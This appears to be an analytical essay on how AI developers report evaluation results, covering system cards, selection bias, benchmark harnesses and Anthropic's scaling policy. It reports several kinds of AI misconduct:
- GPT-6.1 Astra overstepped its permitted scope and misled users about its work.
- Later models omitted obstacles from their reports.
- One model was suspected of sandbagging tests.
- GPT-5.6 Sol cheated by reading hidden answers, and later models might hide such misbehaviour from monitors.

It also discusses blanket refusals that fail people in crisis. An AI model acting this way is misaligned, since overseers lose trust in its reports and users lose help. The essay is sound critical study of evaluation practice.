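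The question of what the scores mean now arises at the Critical threshold, one level above High. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the models are Critical in biology but is not confident that they aren't. Scores fell slightly on OpenAI's own tests for the High level and rose slightly on its tests for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The evaluators may also have measured different skills. Either way, OpenAI published these results, so readers could see that the evidence was mixed.

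Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a decision that formal tests could no longer settle. One of the company's thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so the tests could not rule it out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

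A reader can check whether the survey question matches the threshold and see that the answers all pointed the same way. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the survey or examine the daily work behind the participants' answers. The participants were well placed to notice weaknesses that a short test would miss, but they were few, and they worked for the company whose model they were judging. Still, Anthropic disclosed which evidence it relied on, so a reader who distrusts a staff survey can object to it specifically.

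### Models that never get a report

Some models reach customers without a system card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it said was better at programming than some of its existing models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model would get no separate card because it was "not a frontier model". That might be a reasonable way to decide which models to test most for catastrophic risks, but it is less helpful to a customer who wants to know how often the model makes things up or follows harmful instructions.

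A model that a developer decides not to release is even less likely to get a card. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had called off the launch after internal tests. Most of what the public knows comes from the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which other outlets summarised.

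The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own, and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe. It also misled users about what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it did poorly on instruction-following tests.

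The improvements and the faults may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain told the Journal it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause that followed the network incident earlier that month. It planned to investigate the cause, reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, and reward the correct behaviour in further training.

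OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra, found particular faults and gave up the launch, which is unusually good evidence that evaluations can change a release decision. But the evidence consists of a few remarks to a journalist. In an interview quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. The press accounts don't report where the bar was, how often the model failed or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra.

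OpenAI publishes this kind of information for models it releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, including a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI's October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several of the same topics for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series. OpenAI could presumably have produced similar tables for GPT-6.1 Astra. The updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include no card for that model, although the list is incomplete and also omits the GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI says the page covers how "deployed models" perform.

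In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, published on November 17, OpenAI says that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released these models. The fault may have been much milder this time. But OpenAI compares the new models there with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, and it uses the same baseline for the new Astra in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These comparisons don't show whether OpenAI had largely repaired the fault or had become more willing to accept it.

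### What selection by release does to the record

If developers publish reports only for models they release, the results that stopped a release will be under-represented, even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a developer tests how often 20 models make false reports about their own work, and holds back any model that does so in more than 5% of tasks. Sixteen models pass, with an average rate of 2%, and four fail, with an average of 12%. The developer knows that the average across all 20 models is 4% and that one in five was over the limit, but readers see only the 16 that passed, with their average of 2%.

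This doesn't matter much to a customer, who will use one of the 16 models and has accurate figures for it. But it would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know how often training produces a deceptive model. It would also badly mislead a regulator trying to decide whether the developer's limit screens out any models, since 16 passes could come from a strict limit or from one that no model ever fails.

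The selection of evidence can also begin well before release. OpenAI says it introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use Astra and similar models internally. If a version fails that evaluation and the company retrains it, the published card may cover only the version that passed.

Developers can publish results for a model without releasing it generally. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to make the model generally available. But it held the model back largely because the model was so capable at cyberattacks, so the card also advertised Anthropic's technical lead. Developers get no such benefit from reporting that a model misleads its users. The Mythos Preview card therefore shows that publication is practical, but it is weaker evidence that developers will publish embarrassing results. OpenAI has described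 some failures of unreleased models in blog posts, including those that led it to pause internal use of a long-running model, but accounts of selected failures can't replace figures that readers can compare with the next model's.

### Are there good reasons to leave things out?

Publishing some details could help an attacker. For example, a full set of questions about biological weapons might show which steps are hardest. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Reed and colleagues respond that one example question, with dangerous parts removed, would tell readers much of what they need. They cite a private set of 33 bioweapons questions that Anthropic used for Opus 4. Without an example, readers can't tell whether those questions ask for simple facts or for a plan with several steps. For details too sensitive to print, STREAM accepts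 a statement from a third party who has seen them.

Most of the missing information is much less dangerous than that. An attacker learns very little from the number of attempts, the margin of error or the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. On versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. At least one company published each item, so danger is unlikely to explain either omission.

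Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding some elicitation methods. A developer may have spent months on the prompts and tools that get the best performance from its model, and competitors could copy them. But the developer can say how many attempts it allowed and whether the model had internet access without publishing the prompts. Staufer and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages from the published version, which would still let readers see a description of the rest. Several companies already share more detail with national AI safety institutes than with the public, so they have some experience adjusting how much they disclose to different readers.

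Some gaps in a report take more work to fill than others. Better elicitation takes staff time and computing power, and developers sometimes test under tight deadlines before a release. Writing down a result that already exists takes much less work. Some details STREAM asks for, such as the number of questions in a public benchmark, are in the benchmark's original paper. Stein-Perlman thinks that explaining how a company interprets its results, and what would change its mind, "should be easy".

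A company can easily report what would have reversed its decision only if it has settled that question itself. OpenAI's framework leaves room for holistic judgement, and a release committee may weigh ten imperfect tests without agreeing on what would have changed its view. In that case, the report omits the condition because the committee never agreed on one. A developer that had to publish such a condition would first have to agree on it, which might improve its decisions as well as its reports.

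### A record for each result

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a common record for information about the model, the benchmark and the particular test run. They based the framework on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a public tool that fills in much of the record automatically from existing databases. The tool has separate views for researchers and for people who work on policy.

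The record links each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, can find out that this is its accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version. Without this link, the reader might compare the score with another model's score on different questions.

The researchers applied the tool to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as a setting or the prompt format. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers' reports included none of these details and the outsiders' included 16.6%. These figures are based on what the databases contain, so they may miss details that a developer published only in a long PDF.

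Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Reuel and colleagues begin their framework with an evaluation's goals and context, where a developer could naturally name the decision a result informed and the intended readers. But the researchers deliberately limited the automatic fields to information likely to appear in published documents, because people tend not to fill in long new forms. Pilot runs and commitments made before a test belong in linked records, such as a plan registered in advance. Readers can therefore use the tool to see that a published score lacks a prompt or a setting, but it has no entry for a result the developer never published.

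## Can a score chosen for publication also guide the developer?

A published score can guide a developer's own decisions if the developer decided how to produce it before seeing any results. A developer that picks a score because it is high will tend to overestimate its own model. Leaving out whole tests or models distorts the record, as described above, but a reported score can also mislead, for reasons that need different remedies. The developer may have submitted the luckiest of several variants, chosen a favourable test harness, trained the model on material close to the test, or reported an average that hides the requests the model handles badly.

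### The luckiest of ten variants

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all equally good, and each would answer 60% of an endless supply of questions correctly. The developer tests each variant once. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about the sampling error on a test of 600 questions. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the expected best score is

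60 + (1.54 × 2) ≈ 63.1%.

Publishing the best score overstates the model's ability by about 3 points on average, even though the developer ran all ten tests properly. The best score will be below 60% only if all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand times. The expected best score rises slowly with the number of variants, from 61.1% for two to about 64% for 27.

The same figure would mislead the developer's own staff. If the previous model's true ability was 61%, they would think the new model was two points better when it was one point worse.

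Real variants usually differ in ability. Suppose their true abilities also vary around 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten then has an expected score of about 64.4% and an expected true ability of about 62.2%, so about half of its lead over the average is luck. Testing ten variants and keeping the winner is therefore a sensible way to find a better model, but the winning score shouldn't be treated as a forecast of how the model will do in use. To get a fair forecast, the developer can test the winner again on new questions and use only the second score.

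### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers could test unreleased variants there privately and keep the results to themselves. The researchers analysed about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

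Researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the ratings. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1,097 and 1,059, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

They also argued that some developers had much more data from the site to train on. By their estimate, Google had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. When the researchers added arena data to a model's training in one experiment, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, did not improve.

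LMArena disputed much of the study. It replied that developers have good reason to test several variants, because they learn which one people prefer, and that new votes after release gradually reduce any advantage a model gained by luck. It also objected that the 112% figure came from Arena-Hard, where an AI model judges the answers, and not from the arena itself. A Google DeepMind researcher said the study had miscounted his company's private variants.

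LMArena is right that choosing between variants can find a better model, and new votes work much like the retest described above. But a developer that announces its rating on launch day gets the publicity before those votes come in. The count of 27 variants doesn't show how much of Meta's rating was luck, because the variants may have differed considerably.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it promoted the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was in second place. LMArena later added the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd, according to press reports at the time. The high rating may have been accurate for the experimental version, but it was a poor guide to the model Meta had released, and new votes on the experimental version could not have fixed that.

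### What Goodhart's law covers

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The same reasoning applies to a test on which more able models tend to score higher. Once developers work to raise the score, some of what they do will raise it without raising the ability, so the score becomes a weaker guide to ability, though it may still be somewhat useful.

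Training towards a known test is the clearest example. A model may have seen the questions in training or learned a shortcut that satisfies the grader, even if nobody intended to deceive. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding on a release. If they use the same prompts each time, the score will rise partly because they have fixed the model's failures on those particular prompts. In the invented case from earlier, a developer fixed 18 failures and then published a score of 99.8%. That score is trustworthy only if the retest used prompts the team had not worked on.

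Whether Goodhart's law covers selecting the luckiest of ten variants depends on how the law is defined. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), include it as the "regressional" form, in which selecting for a high measurement also selects for a high error. It is doubtful that Goodhart's own wording covers this case, since the test may still measure each variant as well as before.

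Choosing a favourable harness or prompt is different again, because the advantage would persist in a retest. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7% using chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps before answering, but the rival models had been tested without it. Tested the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Both GPT-4o scores were accurate and the caption disclosed the prompting, but only the lower score was comparable with the rivals' scores.

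An average score can mislead even when nobody has tried to raise it. Chan points out that Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. A software company relying on the overall score would have picked the wrong model. If a developer then raised its average by working only on the easiest subjects, Goodhart's law would also apply.

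### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same set of test runs can yield several defensible scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and reported the results as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running.

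Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
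| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A customer who wants to hand work to the model should start with the 11.3-hour figure, in which cheating counts as failure, because a program that passes its tests only because the model read the answers is no use to them. The figure may understate what the model could do if it had to work honestly, though, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

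A researcher tracking ability over time might prefer to exclude the runs in which the model cheated, which gives an estimate of 71 hours. But excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The model may also have cheated more on tasks it found hard, in which case the remaining runs overstate its ability.

A security team would want to know how often the model gets the result it is after by any means, and the figure of more than 270 hours comes closest to measuring that. But hours are an awkward unit even for a security team, because they are based on how long a person would take to do the task properly, and finding the answer in a hidden file may take minutes.

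METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied largely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer seeking a headline could still have accurately quoted METR's 270-hour figure.

OpenAI's engineers could learn more from the cheating itself, since each case points to a fault in the model or the test. But they would need to be careful about using the cheating rate as a target. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough to be caught, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less open misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating would look good in a system card whether models were cheating less or hiding it better.

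### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules as it plays. Its score compares the model's efficiency, in actions taken, with that of human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with its Provider Adapter harness.

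The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra had to decide what to carry forward in notes. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and used compaction, which summarises older material when a conversation gets long.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses both in its products.

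The 99.9% score is the better guide for a software developer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own tools, because it shows what the model can do with the features it comes with. A researcher comparing models from different companies needs the 62.7% score, because ARC Prize gives every model the same simple interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

The labels were sometimes dropped. OpenAI gave the score as 99.9% on its launch page. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still showed an enormous improvement, so OpenAI had little need for the more flattering one.

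The headline figure is also the best of several scores. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with the Provider Adapter the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The top score came from the "high" setting, while "max", which should allow more reasoning, scored 98.6%. The difference is small and may be due to chance.

OpenAI's engineers can learn more from the scores on both harnesses than from either score alone. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness. The gap suggests that much of Astra's difficulty on the Standard harness was in keeping track of what it had learned, which an engineer could work on.

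### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

In safety tests, the scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that these tests help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what its next round of safety training should address. It also warns that evaluations are easy to game, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

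Its main example is the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the post on suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question on the subject would do very well on a refusal test but would fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. The test would lack construct validity, meaning it would not measure what it is supposed to. A developer that used the test to guide training could make the model worse while improving its published score.

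Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate questions while withholding operational details that could enable harm. Subject experts should help decide what counts as a good answer.

A public index launched in December 2026 takes a similar approach. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one of its own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is fairer than a refusal rate, but a combined score can hide whether a model answers too many harmful requests or refuses too many harmless ones. If the two rates had equal weight, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would tie with a model that managed 90% and 79%,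 even though their developers would need to make nearly opposite changes.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. In Kumari's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's approach uses a second AI model to play the user and adapt to the answers. A single inappropriate response fails the whole conversation.

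Counting a conversation as a failure if any turn fails can make the same behaviour look much worse. If a model responds well in 98% of turns and its failures are independent, it gets through a five-turn conversation without a failure about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The 90% figure is closer to what a persistent user would experience, and the true figure could be lower because real failures tend to come later in a conversation.

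AI judges may also overlook harmful material, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company, so Anthropic recommends checking them against human experts. It also wants developers to use fresh test data, report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can repeat the test.

### Anthropic's measure of its own research

The examples so far are mostly tests of a model, but in September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of its own work. The R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while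 a person supervises.

Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least collaborated by doing large parts of a task under close direction.

The company based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. This avoids some weaknesses of its earlier evidence, a staff survey about model use. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

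But Anthropic used its own models for the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's November warning about judges that favour their own company's models also applies here. If Anthropic switches to a newer Claude as the rater, the index could also change even if the work hasn't.

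Anthropic said it would publish such figures regularly to give the public, governments and researchers a better view of AI progress. It is hard to say whether publication would push the number up or down. Anthropic was weeks away from registering to sell shares, and a high figure makes Claude look impressive to investors, but it also gives regulators a reason to worry.

Outsiders read the 26% figure differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Business Today stressed that Anthropic was not claiming Claude could build its successor alone. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included it in a list of complaints about the company's conduct, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

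The index measures a share of the work, not speed. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did that part instantly, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work.

METR looked at speed more directly, using internal data and staff interviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Speed is also closer to what Anthropic has to judge, since its safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".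 Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of the pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic published figures on its monitoring at the same time. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions by the AI agents doing its research and engineering, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A rate this low could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. Someone running the monitor would need to know how many of the blocked actions were harmful and how many harmful ones got through.

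### When one score can serve both uses

A developer that wants to publish a score and also rely on it should decide before testing which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, how to choose between variants and how to handle cheating. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested Sol, so readers could tell which of the three figures was the usual one. A method chosen in advance can still turn out to be poor, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3. The developer can then add a labeled result from a better method and keep the original for comparison.

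It should also report every run. The developer with ten equal variants could publish all ten scores and the winner's score on new questions. Both outside readers and a manager who had heard only about the 63% would then see that the scores cluster around 60%.

The developer should also report the uncertainty, but that doesn't correct for the selection. With a standard error of 2 points, the usual 95% interval around 63.1% runs from about 59% to 67%. This includes the true value of 60%, but its centre is about 3 points too high. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine variants will still expect the model to score higher than it should.

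The developer should count failures both by kind and in total. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the task into five stages and corrected its statistics as though each stage were a separate question. That correction made it harder for any result to count as significant, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. In Chan's view, the stages were parts of one task, and adding them together showed that GPT-4 did help people with some expertise.

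For some internal decisions, a developer needs a comparison that a single published score can't provide. Anthropic's November post distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. A score of 98% for a finished model may be all a customer needs. But to find out whether a new classifier is responsible for that score, the developer has to run the same test with the classifier switched off.

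## Do costly consequences bias a developer's judgement of danger?

Severe consequences for finding a model dangerous can put pressure on its developer to judge it safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that he felt this pressure while working on Anthropic's safety framework, though he doesn't think it led the company to any unreasonable judgements. Outsiders have no good way to check whether it did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most severe consequence, an implied commitment to pause development. The change probably makes it easier for the company to be candid about danger, but it also makes it easier to continue development after reporting danger.

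### How a commitment puts a price on a finding

A developer can run its tests properly, publish every score and still reach a biased conclusion if one conclusion would have far worse consequences for it than the other. Anthropic deliberately attached such consequences to its conclusions. When it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

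The burden of declaring a threshold crossed therefore depended on how close the safeguards were to being ready. It was fairly light in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections it had already prepared. It looked much heavier at the levels above. Anthropic had left the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards largely undefined, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. RAND, a research organisation, has called security against the most capable of those attackers "currently not possible".

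Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar.

### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, later advised Anthropic on its policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the rewrite the following month and later led it.

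Karnofsky's account concerns two thresholds in version 2 of Anthropic's policy. CBRN-4 was the next level up for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Staff knew that declaring either threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky thought a pause would bring little public benefit. It seemed to him that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think any of the company's calls were unreasonable, but he says he felt the pressure himself and wishes it had not existed.

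When a critic took this as a sign of bad governance, Karnofsky replied that he meant the kind of psychological pressure people feel when they have to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

This testimony comes from one insider with a stake in the matter. He had argued for the change for a year, and one of his main arguments is that the old policy distorted judgement. A commenter on his post pointed out that he also stands to gain financially, through marriage, when Anthropic sells shares to the public. On the other hand, the admission reflects badly on assessments he helped with, and Anthropic's own announcement of version 3 does not rely on it. His account is good evidence of the pressure he felt but weaker evidence of whether the judgements were sound, since people under pressure may not notice its effect on them.

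Avoiding an "unreasonable" judgement is also a low bar when the evidence is unclear, as it was here. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Suppose careful assessors could put the probability that a model is dangerous anywhere between 5% and 30%. A developer that always settled near 5% would never make an unreasonable judgement, but it would probably understate the danger on average.

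### When should a developer declare danger?

A simple rule helps to separate two effects that a high cost can have. A developer should declare a model dangerous when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the harm that declaring would avert if it is, and c is the cost of declaring. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold: declare when p is above c ÷ L.

Suppose L is 10. The developer should declare once p is above 0.1 if declaring costs 1, but only once p is above 0.6 if declaring costs 6. Evidence that puts p at 0.3 therefore leads to a declaration only in the first case.

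A developer that follows this rule honestly changes its decision but still estimates the probability at 0.3. If it publishes that figure, readers can accept the estimate and dispute how the company weighs the consequences. The figure is distorted only if the consequences affect the estimate itself, for instance because staff who dread a pause persuade themselves that the probability is 0.08 rather than 0.3.

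A fixed threshold in a published policy makes the second effect more likely. Suppose a company expects declaring to cost 1 and commits to declare whenever p is above 0.1, but the cost turns out to be 6. Leaders who would rather not declare can't argue that the cost is too high, because the policy doesn't take the cost into account. They can only argue that p is below 0.1, so all the pressure falls on the estimate of p. Karnofsky feared something similar for Risk Reports under version 2, where he expected the writers would constantly have to argue either that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the required standard.

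If the developer publishes only a yes or no, readers can't tell an honest estimate from a biased one. "Below the threshold" could follow from an estimate of 0.02, an honest estimate of 0.09, or an estimate of 0.3 that somebody argued down.

Any bias would depend on the consequences the developer expects, which may be milder than its policy suggests. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical without the full halt in development that its framework seemed to require. Declaring a model dangerously capable also advertises its power to customers, which may offset part of the loss. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence that a company would declare danger when doing so would seriously harm its business.

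### From version 2 to version 3

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy combined three jobs: recommending what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing risk in public, and pushing the company to improve its safeguards. Version 3, released on February 24, 2026, separates them.

Under version 2, Anthropic said it would have to protect against theft by state-level attackers at higher capability levels. It now recommends that standard for all developers, and plans to adopt stronger measures of this kind if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. On its own, it commits to less, mainly keeping the ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund stress that it did not weaken any existing protection.

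Anthropic now assesses risk in published Risk Reports, which describe the level of risk and don't have to show that a model meets a standard. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for improving its safeguards. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic grades its own progress in public but says the goals are not hard commitments.

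In terms of the rule, version 3 lowers c and lets Anthropic state p without committing to an action. Karnofsky expects this to make it "easier to be honest" in the reports.

The pressure could instead bias a developer's estimate of how much it adds to the overall risk. Since version 2, an escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to that risk. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on this clause, it would have had a perverse incentive to argue that its contribution was small even when it wasn't.

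Much the same incentive seems to remain under version 3. A leader who wants to release a risky model no longer has to show that the risk is low, but showing that rivals are creating most of the risk would still help. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. This requirement gives some protection, provided they are willing to challenge the estimate.

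Some of the cost remains as well, since a finding of high risk could still alarm customers, investors and regulators.

A little evidence suggests that Anthropic has been more candid since the policy changed. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour, though only by one step on a verbal scale. But the models had also changed, and the old policy (version 2) had no threshold for that risk, so Anthropic might have published the same estimate under it.

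AI research could provide a harder test. Version 3.0 set a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace uses a different baseline but is close enough to the threshold to make the judgement difficult. If Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, version 3.0 would commit it to pursuing goals on its roadmap, which is far less burdensome than a pause.

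### The incentive not to look

Williams and Freund describe an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. A developer may also have an incentive not to run the test, and a skipped test is harder for outsiders to notice because it leaves no finding to dispute.

Suppose p is 0.05, L is 10 and c is 1, so the developer doesn't have to declare. It could run a test that has a 10% chance of raising p to 0.41 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.01. Only the first result would lead to a declaration. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the test is worth 0.1 × (0.41 × 10 − 1) = 0.31 on average. But a company that bears the cost of declaring and little of the harm expects to lose 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 by running it. If declaring costs 6 and the company still has to do it, the expected loss is 0.6.

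A duty to publish can have a similar effect even if finding a problem would not lead to a pause. A developer that must disclose every problem it finds risks embarrassment each time it looks for one.

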